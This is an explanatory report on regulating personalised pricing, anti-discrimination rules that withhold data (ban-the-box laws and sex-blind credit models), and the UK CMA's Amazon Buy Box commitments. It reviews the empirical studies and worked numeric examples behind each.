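Maryland's ban on personalised prices applies only to groceries. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* covers food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and grocery delivery services. Since 1 October 2026, they may not use personal data to charge a customer more for food that is exempt from sales tax. The act makes exceptions for promotions, loyalty programmes and differences in cost. Sellers may also personalise prices if the customer consents, according to Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized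 Food Pricing* (2026).

A separate part of the Maryland act bars sellers from using data that reveal a legally protected characteristic, even by implication, if the effect is to deny a customer an advantage that others get. The state must give a seller 45 days to fix a violation before taking action, and customers can't sue under the act.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright, but it can act against deceptive or unfair practices. In August 2026 it proposed to treat personalised pricing as probably unlawful if customers reasonably expect one price for everybody and the seller doesn't clearly disclose that the price is personalised, on what basis, and from what kinds of data. Comments closed on 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment*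 (2026). Even a final version would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a seller broke an existing law.

Other places are moving towards bans. New Jersey's governor signed one in July (ABC7 New York, *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey*, 2026). Connecticut and Seattle also have bans, and New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for one on 12 November (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026). New York State's legislature voted for a ban in June (Campbell, *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*, 2026). The governor had not signed that bill by 13 November.

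### How sellers can respond

A firm can get around a ban most easily by calling the low price a discount. Suppose a supermarket wants to charge one customer $10 and another $4. In Maryland, it can't use the first customer's data to raise her price from $4 to $10. But it can set a shelf price of $10 for everyone and send the second customer a $6 coupon through its loyalty programme. Both customers then pay what they would have paid without the ban. The Maryland act forbids a "higher" price but does not define the ordinary price used for comparison.

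New York's lawmakers tried to deal with this in one version of their bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). It defines a reference price, which the seller must have offered to the public for a reasonable time, and allows personal discounts from that price only on certain grounds, such as being a veteran or having bought from the same firm before. The seller must disclose the conditions and give the discount to anyone who meets them, and can't combine a customer's purchase history with other data about her. Fines would be up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

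These conditions would make it harder to target a discount at one person, but a seller could still target groups. If new customers are usually the ones who would pay only $4, a supermarket can charge $10 and offer $6 off the first order. This resembles the earlier student discount, which made customers better off, so closing every loophole wouldn't obviously help them.

Sellers can respond differently to Maryland's consent exception, by raising their ordinary price and offering the old one to customers who hand over their data. Customers who withhold their data to protect their privacy then pay more, and the seller gets data about the rest.

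Disclosure rules also have weaknesses. New York's required disclosure uses the same wording whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price, so customers can't tell which it did. A shop that worries the label will put customers off may drop its personal discounts along with its surcharges. If most shops keep personalising prices and most online prices carry the label, it won't help anyone decide where to buy.

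Customers would learn more under the FTC's version. If a ride-hailing company had to disclose that it charges more to people who don't have a rival's app on their phones, many passengers would install the rival's app. This kind of gaming is useful because it makes prices easier to compare. However, the FTC's duty to disclose depends on what customers expect. The duty may lapse once personalised prices become familiar in a market, because customers then no longer expect a single price. Firms could therefore help end the duty by breaking the rule often enough to make such prices familiar.

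Warning periods weaken the New York and Maryland laws. A seller that stops personalising prices when the state warns it pays no fine, so it risks no fine by personalising them until then, though it may still worry about legal bills and its reputation. The New York bill would let the attorney general sue without first sending a warning letter.

Maryland's size limit also lets smaller food shops personalise prices while their larger rivals can't, as in the example with loyal customers. This is probably a minor problem, since small grocers rarely have the data to personalise them well. It would matter more if a software company sold them the predictions they need.

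### The case for and against

Supporters' best argument is that limits protect customers' bargaining power. When a shop charges everyone the same price, customers benefit because the seller doesn't know who would pay more. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that surveillance pricing takes away this advantage of anonymity. In the example, the advantage is the $6 that the first customer keeps when the single price is $4. Supporters also doubt that telling people about the practice is enough. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) urges the FTC to limit harmful uses of personal data and give consumers real control over how firms use their data in pricing. The objection to relying on disclosure is strong where people have no good alternative. For example, a passenger with a dying phone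 and one ride-hailing app gains little from learning why her fare is high.

Critics answer that most customers may be better off with personalised prices. Gilman relies on a study of a European ride-hailing platform by Buchholz and colleagues (2025), who estimated that personalised pricing would slightly lower average prices and expand the market by up to 7.6%, compared with a single pricing rule for everyone. About 62.5% of riders would gain, including those most sensitive to price. Gilman points out that these riders are often those least able to afford higher prices.

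The same study also offers some support for limits. Personalised pricing slightly reduced average consumer welfare, because the platform raised prices for riders who were least likely to go elsewhere, and their losses outweighed everyone else's gains. It also left riders worse off, and the platform better off, than a system in which drivers bid for each ride and the platform took a fixed 10% fee. Whether a ban would help riders therefore depends on what replaces personalised prices, and on whether the regulator judges the result by the number of riders who gain or by their total gain.

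Gilman also objects to the FTC's plan itself. Disclosure costs money, and it could help firms fix prices by revealing their pricing methods to each other. The plan also leaves unclear how many customers must expect a single price before the duty to disclose applies. These are good reasons to write the rule more precisely. They are weaker objections to requiring disclosure in the FTC's own examples, such as a grocer that charges a customer more for milk because she has several children, since hardly anyone would expect that practice.

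There is little evidence on the laws' effects. The FTC issued its statement nine months after New York's act took effect and cited no measurement of what the act had done to prices. Maryland's ban is only two months old. The FTC also acknowledges that little is known about how widely businesses personalise prices. In October it ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to Smalley.

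Maryland may provide the first good test. Researchers could compare grocery prices at its large shops with prices at similar shops across the state line, before and after 1 October 2026. They would need receipts, because shelf prices would not include the coupons and loyalty discounts that the act allows. They would also need to know who stopped buying, because receipts would not show the harm to those people. In the example with two groups, the price stays at $10 for everyone who still buys under an equal-price rule, and only the people who stop buying are harmed.

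## Does withholding sensitive data reduce discrimination?

Maryland's grocery law limits how a shop may use data about its customers. Many anti-discrimination rules also forbid a lender or an employer to use a certain fact about a person, or even to ask for it. Equal treatment, for example, keeps a person's group out of the score and the threshold. Other laws stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal convictions, which are more common in some groups than in others. Under either rule, the lender or employer still has to predict how the applicant will turn out from the information that is left.

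### What replaces the missing fact

When a rule hides a person's group, other facts can serve as proxies for it. Suppose a lender breaks even on an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying. Women repay 90% of the time and men 70%, whatever their job. The applicants are 100 nurses, 80 of them women, and 100 drivers, 10 of them women. If the lender knows applicants' sex, it approves all 90 women and none of the 110 men.

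If a law hides applicants' sex, the lender can still see that nurses repay 86% of the time and drivers 72%, so it approves the nurses and refuses the drivers. A person's job has no effect on repayment in this example, but it is now a proxy for sex. Most of the gap in approvals remains, since 89% of women and 18% of men get loans. Ten reliable women are refused because they drive for a living, and the lender expects to lose money on the 20 male nurses.

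When a rule hides an individual's record, the decision-maker can judge the person by their group's average instead. Suppose 20 out of 100 Black applicants and 10 out of 100 white applicants have a criminal record, and a manager won't hire anyone who has one. An interview is worth $100 to her if the applicant has no record, and costs her $300 if she later discovers one. If she can't see records, it pays to interview a group only if fewer than 25% of its members have one.

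| What the manager knows or believes | Black applicants interviewed | White applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Sees each applicant's record | 80 | 90 |
| Can't see records, judges both groups correctly | 100 | 100 |
| Can't see records, thinks 30% of Black applicants have one | 0 | 100 |

If the manager correctly estimates how many applicants in each group have records, the rule gets everyone an interview, as its supporters hope. If she overestimates the number for Black applicants, the 80 without records lose their interviews too.

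### Job applications without criminal records

Nearly one in three American adults, or about 80 million people, have some kind of criminal record, according to *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (2026). "Ban the box" laws remove the tick-box that asks about convictions from job application forms, but employers can still ask later. New Jersey lets them ask after the first interview, and New York City after a conditional job offer. Supporters hope employers will find it harder to reject someone they have met. They also expect the laws to help Black men, who are more likely to have records.

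Human managers read these applications, and they can often guess an applicant's race from his name. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to entry-level jobs, mainly at shop and restaurant chains, before and after the two laws took effect in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctly Black name and one with a distinctly white name, and randomly chose which applicants had a felony conviction. Then they counted how many employers called back.

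Employers that asked about convictions called back 8.2% of applicants who had one and 13.4% of those who didn't. But the racial gap in callbacks grew much larger once employers could no longer ask. At the employers that removed the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more afterward.

The working-paper version, Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), gives the unadjusted callback rates at these employers.

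| Applicants | Before, no conviction | Before, conviction | After, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.8% | 8.8% | 15.0% |
| Black | 12.7% | 8.4% | 11.0% |

After the laws took effect, employers called back white applicants more often than they had previously called back white applicants without convictions. The callback rate for Black applicants was between the earlier rates for Black applicants with and without convictions, so those with convictions got more callbacks than before and those without got fewer.

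Callback rates also change with the season and the economy. Agan and Starr dealt with this by using employers whose forms the laws didn't change, mostly because they had never asked about convictions. The gap between white and Black applicants shrank by 0.5 percentage points at those employers and grew by 3.2 points at the employers that removed the box. The estimated effect of the laws is the difference:

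3.2 − (−0.5) = 3.7 percentage points

Two other comparisons also suggest that the racial gap is smaller when employers have information about applicants' criminal records. Before the laws, employers that asked about convictions called back 11.1% of white applicants and 10.9% of Black applicants, while those that didn't ask called back 12.5% and 9.4%. In a study summarised by the National Institute of Justice, the racial gap was smaller when applicants could state that they had no record.

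Agan and Starr think employers were relying on exaggerated ideas of how much conviction rates differ by race, like the manager who believed the figure was 30%. Consistent with this, J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that having an equivalency certificate (a GED) instead of a high school diploma made no difference to callbacks, even though it predicts a criminal record much better than race does.

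The experiment measured callbacks, not jobs, and its estimates of the laws' effect only just pass the usual test of statistical significance. About half of the fictitious applicants of each race had a conviction. Starr told Mother Jones, in *“Ban the Box” Helps Ex-Cons Find Work, but May Hurt Prospects* (2016), that the real effect on Black employment would depend on how many Black applicants have records. Going by the unadjusted rates, Black applicants as a group get more callbacks after the laws only if at least 40% of them have convictions. Agan and Starr cite an estimate of 25% for the Black population, and at that share the group's callback rate falls from 11.6% to 11.0%.

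### From callbacks to jobs

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”*, looked for the effect in actual employment. States and cities adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare employment changes in places with and without them. They used the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey, from 2004 to 2014. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, who are the most likely to have been in prison recently.

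The laws reduced employment by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%, among these Black men and by 2.3 points among Hispanic men, though the estimate for Hispanic men was less certain. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to have a job, which suggests that employers were avoiding the people they thought most likely to have a recent conviction, rather than Black men in general. The harm was smaller when unemployment was low, perhaps because employers can't ignore a whole group when applicants are scarce.

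*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) re-examined this result and found that the original study had recorded some of the laws incorrectly. Correcting the errors made little difference to the estimates from the CPS. But Doleac and Hansen had also found a smaller negative effect in the American Community Survey (ACS), and this effect was no longer distinguishable from zero after the corrections.

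Doleac and Hansen preferred the CPS because the ACS changed its employment questions in 2008. However, the ACS is much larger, so it should be better at detecting an effect of the size they reported. Burton and Wasser found no evidence that the mix of people in the surveys or the weighting of their answers explained the disagreement, and only limited evidence that differences in how often each survey is run did. Until someone explains the disagreement, the 5.1% figure is weak evidence of harm.

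*Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) gives another reason for doubt. It extended the CPS analysis to 2019, by which time many more of the laws covered private employers. It found a similar fall in young Black men's employment up to 2014, then a rise of about two points that could easily be due to chance. Over the whole period, it found no statistically significant effect.

The early fall came mostly from laws that applied only to state government jobs, which seemed to cut young Black men's employment by about ten percentage points. Kaestner and Wang consider this implausible, since so few of these men work for the government, and suspect the result is spurious. But they warn that their own study could have missed a modest effect. So there is good evidence that the laws changed which applicants some employers called back, but not that they reduced Black men's employment nationally.

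It is also unclear how much the laws help people with records. Kaestner and Wang review three studies that followed such people. In Craigie's, people with convictions became four percentage points more likely to hold a public-sector job. In the other two, employment among people with records fell by two to three points in Massachusetts and didn't change in Seattle. Weak enforcement may partly explain these results. In 2016, 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still had the banned question on their forms.

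Employers can also comply with a ban on asking about criminal records early in hiring, then reject the same applicants later. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, distinguish a *screening ban*, which delays the question, from a *use prohibition*, which stops an employer from withdrawing an offer unless the record is relevant to the job. They found that after the two policies were introduced together, people with records were no more likely to pass the final background check. They also suggest that employers who lose access to criminal records may rely more on other criteria that are correlated with having a record.

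### When more information helps a disadvantaged group

EconoFact reports that bans on checking applicants' credit histories reduced Black job-seekers' rate of finding work by 7% to 16%. In other research, employment of low-skilled Black men rose by 7% to 30% when employers could test for drugs. The tests let men who didn't use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed from their race.

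But more information doesn't always help. Doleac and Hansen describe a study of a national firm that introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants tend to score lower. The tests led the firm to hire more productive workers but didn't change the racial mix of its hires. Revealing a fact about a group helps the group if the truth is better than employers assumed, and hurts it if the truth is worse. In the manager example, showing her the records helps Black applicants if she believes that 30% of them have a record, but if she already knows the correct figure, 20 of them lose an interview.

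### Lending without data on sex

Unlike a manager reading a name, an algorithm can be run without direct data on a person's group. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated how withholding applicants' sex affects women who apply for non-mortgage loans. They trained models on public data from the lender Home Credit under three kinds of law. Singapore lets lenders collect data on sex and use it in their models. Canada and the European Union let them collect it but not use it to decide on individual loans. The United States forbids both.

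Ovchinnikov gives an example in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. A woman with three years' work experience may be as good a borrower as a man with five. About 80% of past borrowers are men, so a model without data on sex treats everyone with three years' experience much like a man with three years' experience, and refuses them.

Suppose 20 women and 80 men with three years' experience apply for loans. Each woman has an 84% chance of repaying, and each man has a 70% chance. The lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default, so it needs at least a 75% chance of repayment to avoid an expected loss.

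| How the lender uses data on sex | Women approved | Men approved | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an input to the model | 20 | 0 | $7,200 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Only to balance the training data | 20 | 80 | −$8,800 |
| Estimates sex from other data, 91% correctly | 18 | 7 | about $5,100 |

Without data on sex, the model assigns every applicant the average repayment chance of 72.8% and refuses everybody. In the third row, the lender gives women and men equal weight in the training data. This raises the average to 77%, so the model approves everyone, including 80 men on whom the lender expects to lose money.

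The effects on profit were much smaller in the simulation, which covered all applicants rather than only those near the threshold. Excluding sex made discrimination nearly 2.8 times as large and reduced profit by about 0.25%. Balancing the training data reduced discrimination but lowered accuracy and profit by varying amounts. Using data on sex to choose the model's general settings, but not to score applicants, also reduced discrimination. A lender that works in several countries could also learn to estimate applicants' sex in countries where it may collect that data, then estimate it in countries where it may not. These estimates were up to 91% accurate, and using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%.

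Excluding sex affects simple and complex models differently. In a simple statistical model, other facts absorb part of its effect, as the applicant's job did in the nurses and drivers example. Kelley and colleagues found that the harm in machine-learning models came from changes in training, including which facts the model selected. According to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour*, some facts are useful only in combination with sex, so the model drops them when sex is missing. Even so, the machine-learning models discriminated less than the simple ones and were more profitable.

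Kelley and colleagues measured discrimination by comparing men's and women's *positive predictive value*, which normally means the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender has probably been stricter with women, but the gap doesn't show how many good applicants it refused. The 2.8 figure therefore doesn't mean that lenders would refuse 2.8 times as many women.

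*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares groups by how profitable their loans were, a measure closer to the lender's own aims. It audits about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender whose model excludes race and sex. If loans to one group earn more, the lender could have offered that group better terms. A regulator can make this comparison only with data on borrowers' groups or estimates of them.

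Evidence from Mexico supports using data on sex. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning* reports that, in a test on data from a large online lender, training separate models for men and women made lending fairer with little effect on accuracy.

These results depend on whether the withheld data would raise or lower a group's scores. In Kelley and colleagues' data, women repay better than otherwise similar men, so a model given applicants' gender raises women's scores. If a protected group repaid less often than similar people outside it, a model given group membership would lower its members' scores, and a ban could protect them. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that a result about women and loans also holds for race or for another product.

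### When a ban is worth its costs

The best argument for a ban is that it keeps prejudiced decision-makers from learning the fact they would misuse. Suppose 100 creditworthy women each apply to one lender, and 30 of them have only three years' experience. Without a ban, unprejudiced lenders approve every woman and prejudiced lenders approve none. With a ban, lenders can't tell who is a woman, so they all approve the 70 women with more experience and refuse the other 30. The ban gets women more loans if more than 30% of lenders are prejudiced.

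But a prejudiced lender can estimate sex too. A lender that guesses correctly 91% of the time can turn away about 64 of the 70 women despite the ban. The ban then helps women only if more than about 83% of lenders are prejudiced. So a ban on using sex also needs to cover estimates, and a regulator has to be able to detect their use. The broader ban would also stop well-meaning lenders from using estimates to help women, as Kelley and colleagues suggest.

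Bans are also easy to check, at least partly. An inspector can read a job application form in a minute, but finding out why a manager rejected someone may take a lawsuit. Easy checking matters most when people make the decisions, because a regulator may be able to audit an algorithm. Rambachan and colleagues would hide group membership even from a fully audited algorithm, but they assume that knowing it doesn't improve the prediction, and in the Home Credit data it did.

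Counts of loans and jobs don't measure the benefit of privacy. Someone with a ten-year-old conviction may strongly prefer not to disclose it to every shop where he applies for work. Asking about convictions later in the hiring process can also help him enforce his rights. If an employer withdraws an offer after a background check, he can guess the reason, which he couldn't do if his first application had gone unanswered.

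Zatz, a law professor, argues in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part I* that critics are wrong to blame ban-the-box laws for racial discrimination, and in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part III* he attributes the harm to employers' racial stereotyping. He is right about who is responsible, and American law already forbids employers to act on such stereotypes. But lawmakers still have to predict what employers will do, and J-PAL notes that hiring discrimination laws are notoriously hard to enforce. One possible remedy is to hide names as well as criminal records, so that managers have less information to guess from. Nobody had tested this in the United States when J-PAL wrote its summary.

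For criminal records, adding a ban on their use to a delay may work better than lengthening the delay, because the ban also restricts the final decision. For algorithms, a regulator can let firms collect data on protected groups for testing, even if they may not use it to score individuals. Amazon removed gender and names from the data for a hiring algorithm, but the algorithm still discriminated against women because it had learned from a mostly male workforce. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Amazon discovered this before using the algorithm on real applicants only because it had gender data to test it with.

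## Did regulating Amazon's UK recommendations help buyers and sellers?

Many of the effects described so far come from economic models, which show that an effect is possible and what it depends on. For example, *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires, 2025) cites a model by Hagiu and Jullien in which a website's recommendations change what sellers find worthwhile, giving the website an opportunity to bias its search results. A regulator can't tell from this model how large the effect is on any real website.

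A simulation such as MarketSim estimates the size of an effect, but the estimate depends on the numbers and behaviour that researchers assume. In *Remedies for Self Preferencing*, Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn (2026) studied two European rules, from 2017 and 2024, that restrict how Google favours its own services in search results. They observed that both rules changed the layout and labels of Google's results page, then simulated how these changes affected clicks and found a modest effect.

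A natural experiment measures what happens when a rule changes in one place and not in another. The result includes responses that nobody thought to put in a model, but it comes from one setting and is reliable only if the comparison is sound. Interviews can help explain why people responded as they did.

In May 2024, Amazon stopped favouring offers from its Prime delivery programme in its UK store's recommendations. Cai, Han and Gu (2025), in *Platform Recommendation Algorithms, Niche Market Entry, and Quality Competition*, compared the UK store with the American one before and after the change. They found that UK prices fell slightly but delivery got worse, and concluded that customers bought less.

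### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a group of products sells 1,000 units a week in the UK before a rule takes effect and 1,040 afterwards. Sales have risen by 4%, but the rule may not be the reason. Over the same weeks, sales of similar products in the US, where no rule changed, rise from 5,000 to 5,350, or 7%. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts one change from the other:

effect = change in the UK − change in the US = 4% − 7% = −3 percentage points

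So the rule seems to have reduced sales, even though sales went up. Agan and Starr used the same method to study ban-the-box laws.

The method allows the two stores to differ in size, price or popularity. It assumes only that they would have changed at the same rate without the rule, which researchers call *parallel trends*. If UK sales would have grown by 2% without the rule, the rule actually raised them by 2 points. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the rule, so they usually check whether the two stores changed at the same rate before it.

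### What Amazon agreed to change

Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon, and Amazon's own retail business may be one of them. The product's page prominently displays one offer, called the Featured Offer, with buttons to buy it immediately. The area around the buttons is called the Buy Box. Over 75% of purchases in the UK store go through the Buy Box, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law in the UK (*Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon*, 2023).

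Prime subscribers get fast delivery at no extra cost on eligible offers. To make an offer eligible, a seller can pay Amazon to store and deliver the goods, or deliver them itself to Amazon's standards. Amazon's algorithm gave eligible offers an advantage in selection for the Buy Box, even when the customer wasn't a subscriber. The CMA suspected that the selection process unfairly favoured Amazon's retail business and the sellers that paid for its delivery service.

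Amazon's bias towards its delivery service was probably more important than its bias towards its retail business. Using data on hundreds of thousands of products, Raval (2021) found in *Steering in One Click* that Amazon favoured both, but that favouring the delivery service had much larger effects on the default price and on how often other sellers won the Buy Box.

Amazon promised to choose the Featured Offer by objective criteria that don't discriminate between sellers, and to stop using Prime eligibility as a criterion. It may still consider delivery speed if all sellers can compete on it fairly. In return, the CMA closed its investigation without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. The commitments run until June 2028.

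Haupt's *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* treats rules like this as fairness rules for sellers. Whether an offer belongs to the platform plays the same role as a loan applicant's group. Ignoring this corresponds to equal treatment and has a similar drawback. If Amazon delivers more reliably than other sellers, Prime eligibility helps predict which offer will satisfy a customer, so an algorithm that ignores it may recommend a worse one. Haupt would let a platform consider its own involvement only as far as this helps it accurately predict what customers will click on or buy.

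### Changes in the first 40 days

Cai and colleagues matched 74 groups of similar products in Amazon's UK store with 78 in its US store. They tracked the most-clicked products in each group daily for 40 days before and 40 days after 3 May 2024. Before that date, they found no significant differences between the stores in prices, ratings, clicks, sales ranks or numbers of offers. Afterwards, offers without Prime became Featured Offers more often and stayed featured for longer, which suggests that Amazon changed its algorithm.

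| Outcome | Change in the UK relative to the US |
|---|---|
| Clicks on a product | +0.9% |
| Sales rank (a higher number means worse sales) | +2.6% |
| Product's average rating | −0.001 stars |
| Number of offers for each product | −0.5% |
| Price of the Featured Offer | −0.3% |
| Featured Offers with free delivery | −0.2 percentage points |
| Featured Offers that arrive within five days | −1.4 percentage points |
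| Time to restock a Featured Offer that has sold out | +2.3% |

All of these changes are statistically significant, but with around half a million daily observations, even tiny changes can be significant. The price of a £20 product fell by 6p. For products with five offers, a 0.5% fall in the number of offers means one product in 40 lost an offer.

Cai and colleagues describe the fall in ratings as 0.1%, but their estimate is a thousandth of a star, which is about 0.02% of a 4.5-star rating. Customers' satisfaction could still have changed by more than ratings did, because ratings include years of old reviews. If a product with 1,000 reviews averaging 4.5 stars gets 20 new ones averaging 4.45, its rating falls by a thousandth of a star.

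They also report that delivery became 0.5% slower. This result is hard to interpret because they describe the measure both as a speed and as a number of days, and a fall in the number of days would mean faster delivery. The share of offers that arrive within five days is a clearer measure.

The number of offers fell by 0.9% for products with about 4.5 stars or more, but rose by 1.6% for those with about four stars and by around 12% for those with three or fewer. It fell overall because most of the products in the study had high ratings.

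### Strong and weak sellers

Amazon ranks all the offers for a product. Cai and colleagues compared sellers whose offers ranked in the top 15 on average before the change with sellers whose offers ranked lower.

| Change relative to similar sellers in the US | Higher-ranked sellers | Lower-ranked sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | −0.1% | −1.0% |
| Offers with free delivery | +0.3 points | −0.4 points |
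| Offers that arrive within five days | +0.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Time to restock | −0.2% | +1.2% |

Lower-ranked sellers competed mainly on price, while higher-ranked sellers improved their service and barely cut their prices. Cai and colleagues suggest that prices are easier and quicker to change than service quality, especially for sellers with few resources.

Sellers also changed which products they sold. Those with an average rank better than third sold 3% fewer products in each group and concentrated on popular ones. Those ranked 20th or lower sold 5.6% more products and moved towards less popular ones, where they faced fewer competitors. This explains why popular products lost offers while poorly rated ones gained them.

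The MSI's *Does Regulating Platform Recommendation Algorithms Help Sellers and Buyers?*, a short summary of the research, describes the result as a reduction in "overall variety". This is a little misleading because the study counted the number of offers for each product. A customer looking at a popular kettle had slightly fewer sellers to buy it from, but not necessarily fewer kettles to choose from.

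### How purchases could fall while prices were falling

Across all sellers, the share of offers with free delivery rose slightly, as did the share with fast delivery. Yet both shares fell among the Featured Offers. This was possible because Amazon was now choosing different offers to feature.

Suppose two sellers offer the same phone charger, one for £20 with next-day Prime delivery and the other for £19 with delivery in six days. Amazon used to feature the Prime offer and now features the cheaper one. Buyers who choose the Featured Offer now save £1 but wait five days longer, even though neither seller has changed anything.

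When the Prime offer is featured, 100 people click on the charger and 30 buy it. When the cheaper offer is featured instead, 110 people click, and at the old rate 33 of them would buy. But ten of those 33 need a charger this week, and five of the ten leave without looking at the other offer. Only 28 people buy the charger, so clicks rise by 10% while sales fall by 7%.

Sellers' responses can add to this effect. When lower-ranked sellers have a better chance of winning the Buy Box, they cut their prices to get it, and some spend less on delivery. In Qian and colleagues' model of AI products, stronger price competition also led firms to spend less on quality.

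There is some evidence that customers will pay more for offers from Amazon itself. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) looked at bestselling products in Germany, France and the UK. When Amazon held the Buy Box, the price was 5.7% higher on average, but the product's sales rank was 27.3% better. But these products were also more visible in the store (by 38.6% in the UK), so they may have sold better simply because more people saw them.

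Even if purchases fell, customers as a whole could have gained. On a £20 product, the average customer saved 6p, and 1.4% of Featured Offers no longer arrived within five days. Ignoring the other changes, customers lost on average only if they valued fast delivery at more than about £4.30 (6p divided by 1.4%). Some people would pay that to get a birthday present sooner, but probably few would for a spare phone charger. Cai and colleagues didn't measure what customers would pay for faster delivery, so we can't tell from their results whether customers' total utility rose or fell.

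### Sales rank isn't sales

Amazon doesn't publish how many units each product sells, so the study used each product's sales rank within a category. If a product's sales halve whenever its rank number doubles, a 2.6% higher rank number means about 2.5% fewer sales. The true relationship may be weaker or stronger.

A bigger problem is that a rank compares products with each other. Suppose three kettles sell 100, 90 and 80 units a day. If each loses a tenth of its sales, their ranks stay the same. If the bestseller instead loses 15 sales a day to the second kettle, the two swap places, but customers buy as many kettles as before.

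Cai and colleagues followed the most-clicked products, so a worse average rank means that these products sold less relative to other products in the UK store. Customers may have bought less popular products instead. This is plausible because lower-ranked sellers were starting to sell those products at the time. The study is therefore better evidence that the rule changed which products people bought than that people bought less.

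### Whether the US store is a good comparison

The study has hundreds of thousands of observations but only two stores. If a delivery strike or a sale affected the whole UK store in May, it would change the results for thousands of products at once and look like an effect of the rule. Mother's Day was also at different times: 12 May in the US, during the period after the change, and 10 March in the UK, before the study began. Repeating the comparison for May 2023, before Amazon made the commitments, would be a useful check. If the stores diverged by 1% or 2% then as well, the 2024 results would be weak evidence that the rule had an effect.

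Amazon might also change its American store because of regulation elsewhere. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, examined over 8 million search results from 22 Amazon stores around the world. On average, Amazon's own products ranked 24 places higher than products with similar basic characteristics. Amazon's treatment of its own products changed after the EU announced that its new Digital Markets Act would cover Amazon. But the change also happened in the US and elsewhere, so Waldfogel doubts that it was a targeted response to the EU's rules. If Amazon also made its American Buy Box more neutral in May 2024, comparing the British and American stores would understate the effect of the British rule.

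The rule also started at the same time as Amazon's other commitments to the CMA. Amazon agreed to stop using other sellers' private data to help its own retail business. It also agreed to let sellers that deliver Prime orders themselves negotiate their own rates with delivery companies. Either change could affect prices and delivery, and the study can't separate their effects from those of the new Buy Box.

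### What 40 days can't show

The retail news site ChannelX (2024) reported that Amazon announced the change on 19 January, well before May, so some sellers may have changed their prices or delivery before the study began.

Amazon may also have started using the new algorithm before 3 May. In *Amazon Featured Buy Box Prerequisites* (2024), a discussion on Amazon's seller forum, one seller said that the cheapest offer had started winning the Buy Box on 23 or 24 April, whether or not it came with Prime. Others had lost the Buy Box too, although one of them suspected a glitch. If the new algorithm was already running for the last ten of the 40 days before 3 May, a quarter of the study's "before" period would belong in the "after" period, and the study would measure a 1% effect as 0.75%.

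The 40 days after the change are too few to show how competition will develop. A seller can cut a price in minutes but may need months to find a better delivery company or rent a warehouse closer to its customers. Some of the poor service may come from sellers trying products they will soon drop. The harm could also grow if higher-ranked sellers decide that good service no longer wins enough sales to cover its cost.

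### The CMA's aims and later evidence

The CMA feared that a biased Buy Box would weaken competition on price and delivery, reduce the number of offers and leave customers with less choice, lower quality or higher prices. So far, the measured effect on prices is in the direction it wanted, but the number of offers for popular products has fallen and Featured Offers are delivered more slowly.

The CMA also wanted to protect delivery companies that compete with Amazon. Protecting them could be the rule's main benefit, since sellers no longer need Prime to compete for the Buy Box on equal terms. Cai and colleagues have no data on those companies. They recommend that regulators who restrict Prime's advantage also consider how other sellers can get delivery and stock management of similar quality.

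A longer study of the EU's rules suggests some of these effects may last. For *Shrinking Shelf*, Peukert, Arnorsson and colleagues (2025) collected data every two weeks from Amazon's German, French, British and American stores, starting in April 2023. Their preliminary results show about 7% fewer sellers per product in the EU stores after the Digital Markets Act, relative to the stores outside the EU. Amazon also became 4.8% more likely to hold the Buy Box. One explanation they suggest is that Amazon does well on objective criteria such as fast delivery, so it can win the Buy Box without favouring itself.

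Some companies and organisations warned the CMA that Amazon could choose objective criteria that suit its strengths. The CMA replied that such criteria aren't necessarily anti-competitive, because it objects to discrimination, not to a seller being better. Peukert and colleagues' estimates are uncertain, partly because one of their comparison stores is the UK store, whose rules changed in the same year.

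Amazon had already made another commitment to the EU, to display a second offer. On the phone charger's page, this could let customers choose between the cheap offer and the fast one without searching. The CMA considered asking for the same commitment but decided it was unnecessary if Amazon complied with the others. Cai and colleagues' results strengthen the case for a second offer, since many of the possible losses come from customers who see only a slow offer and leave.

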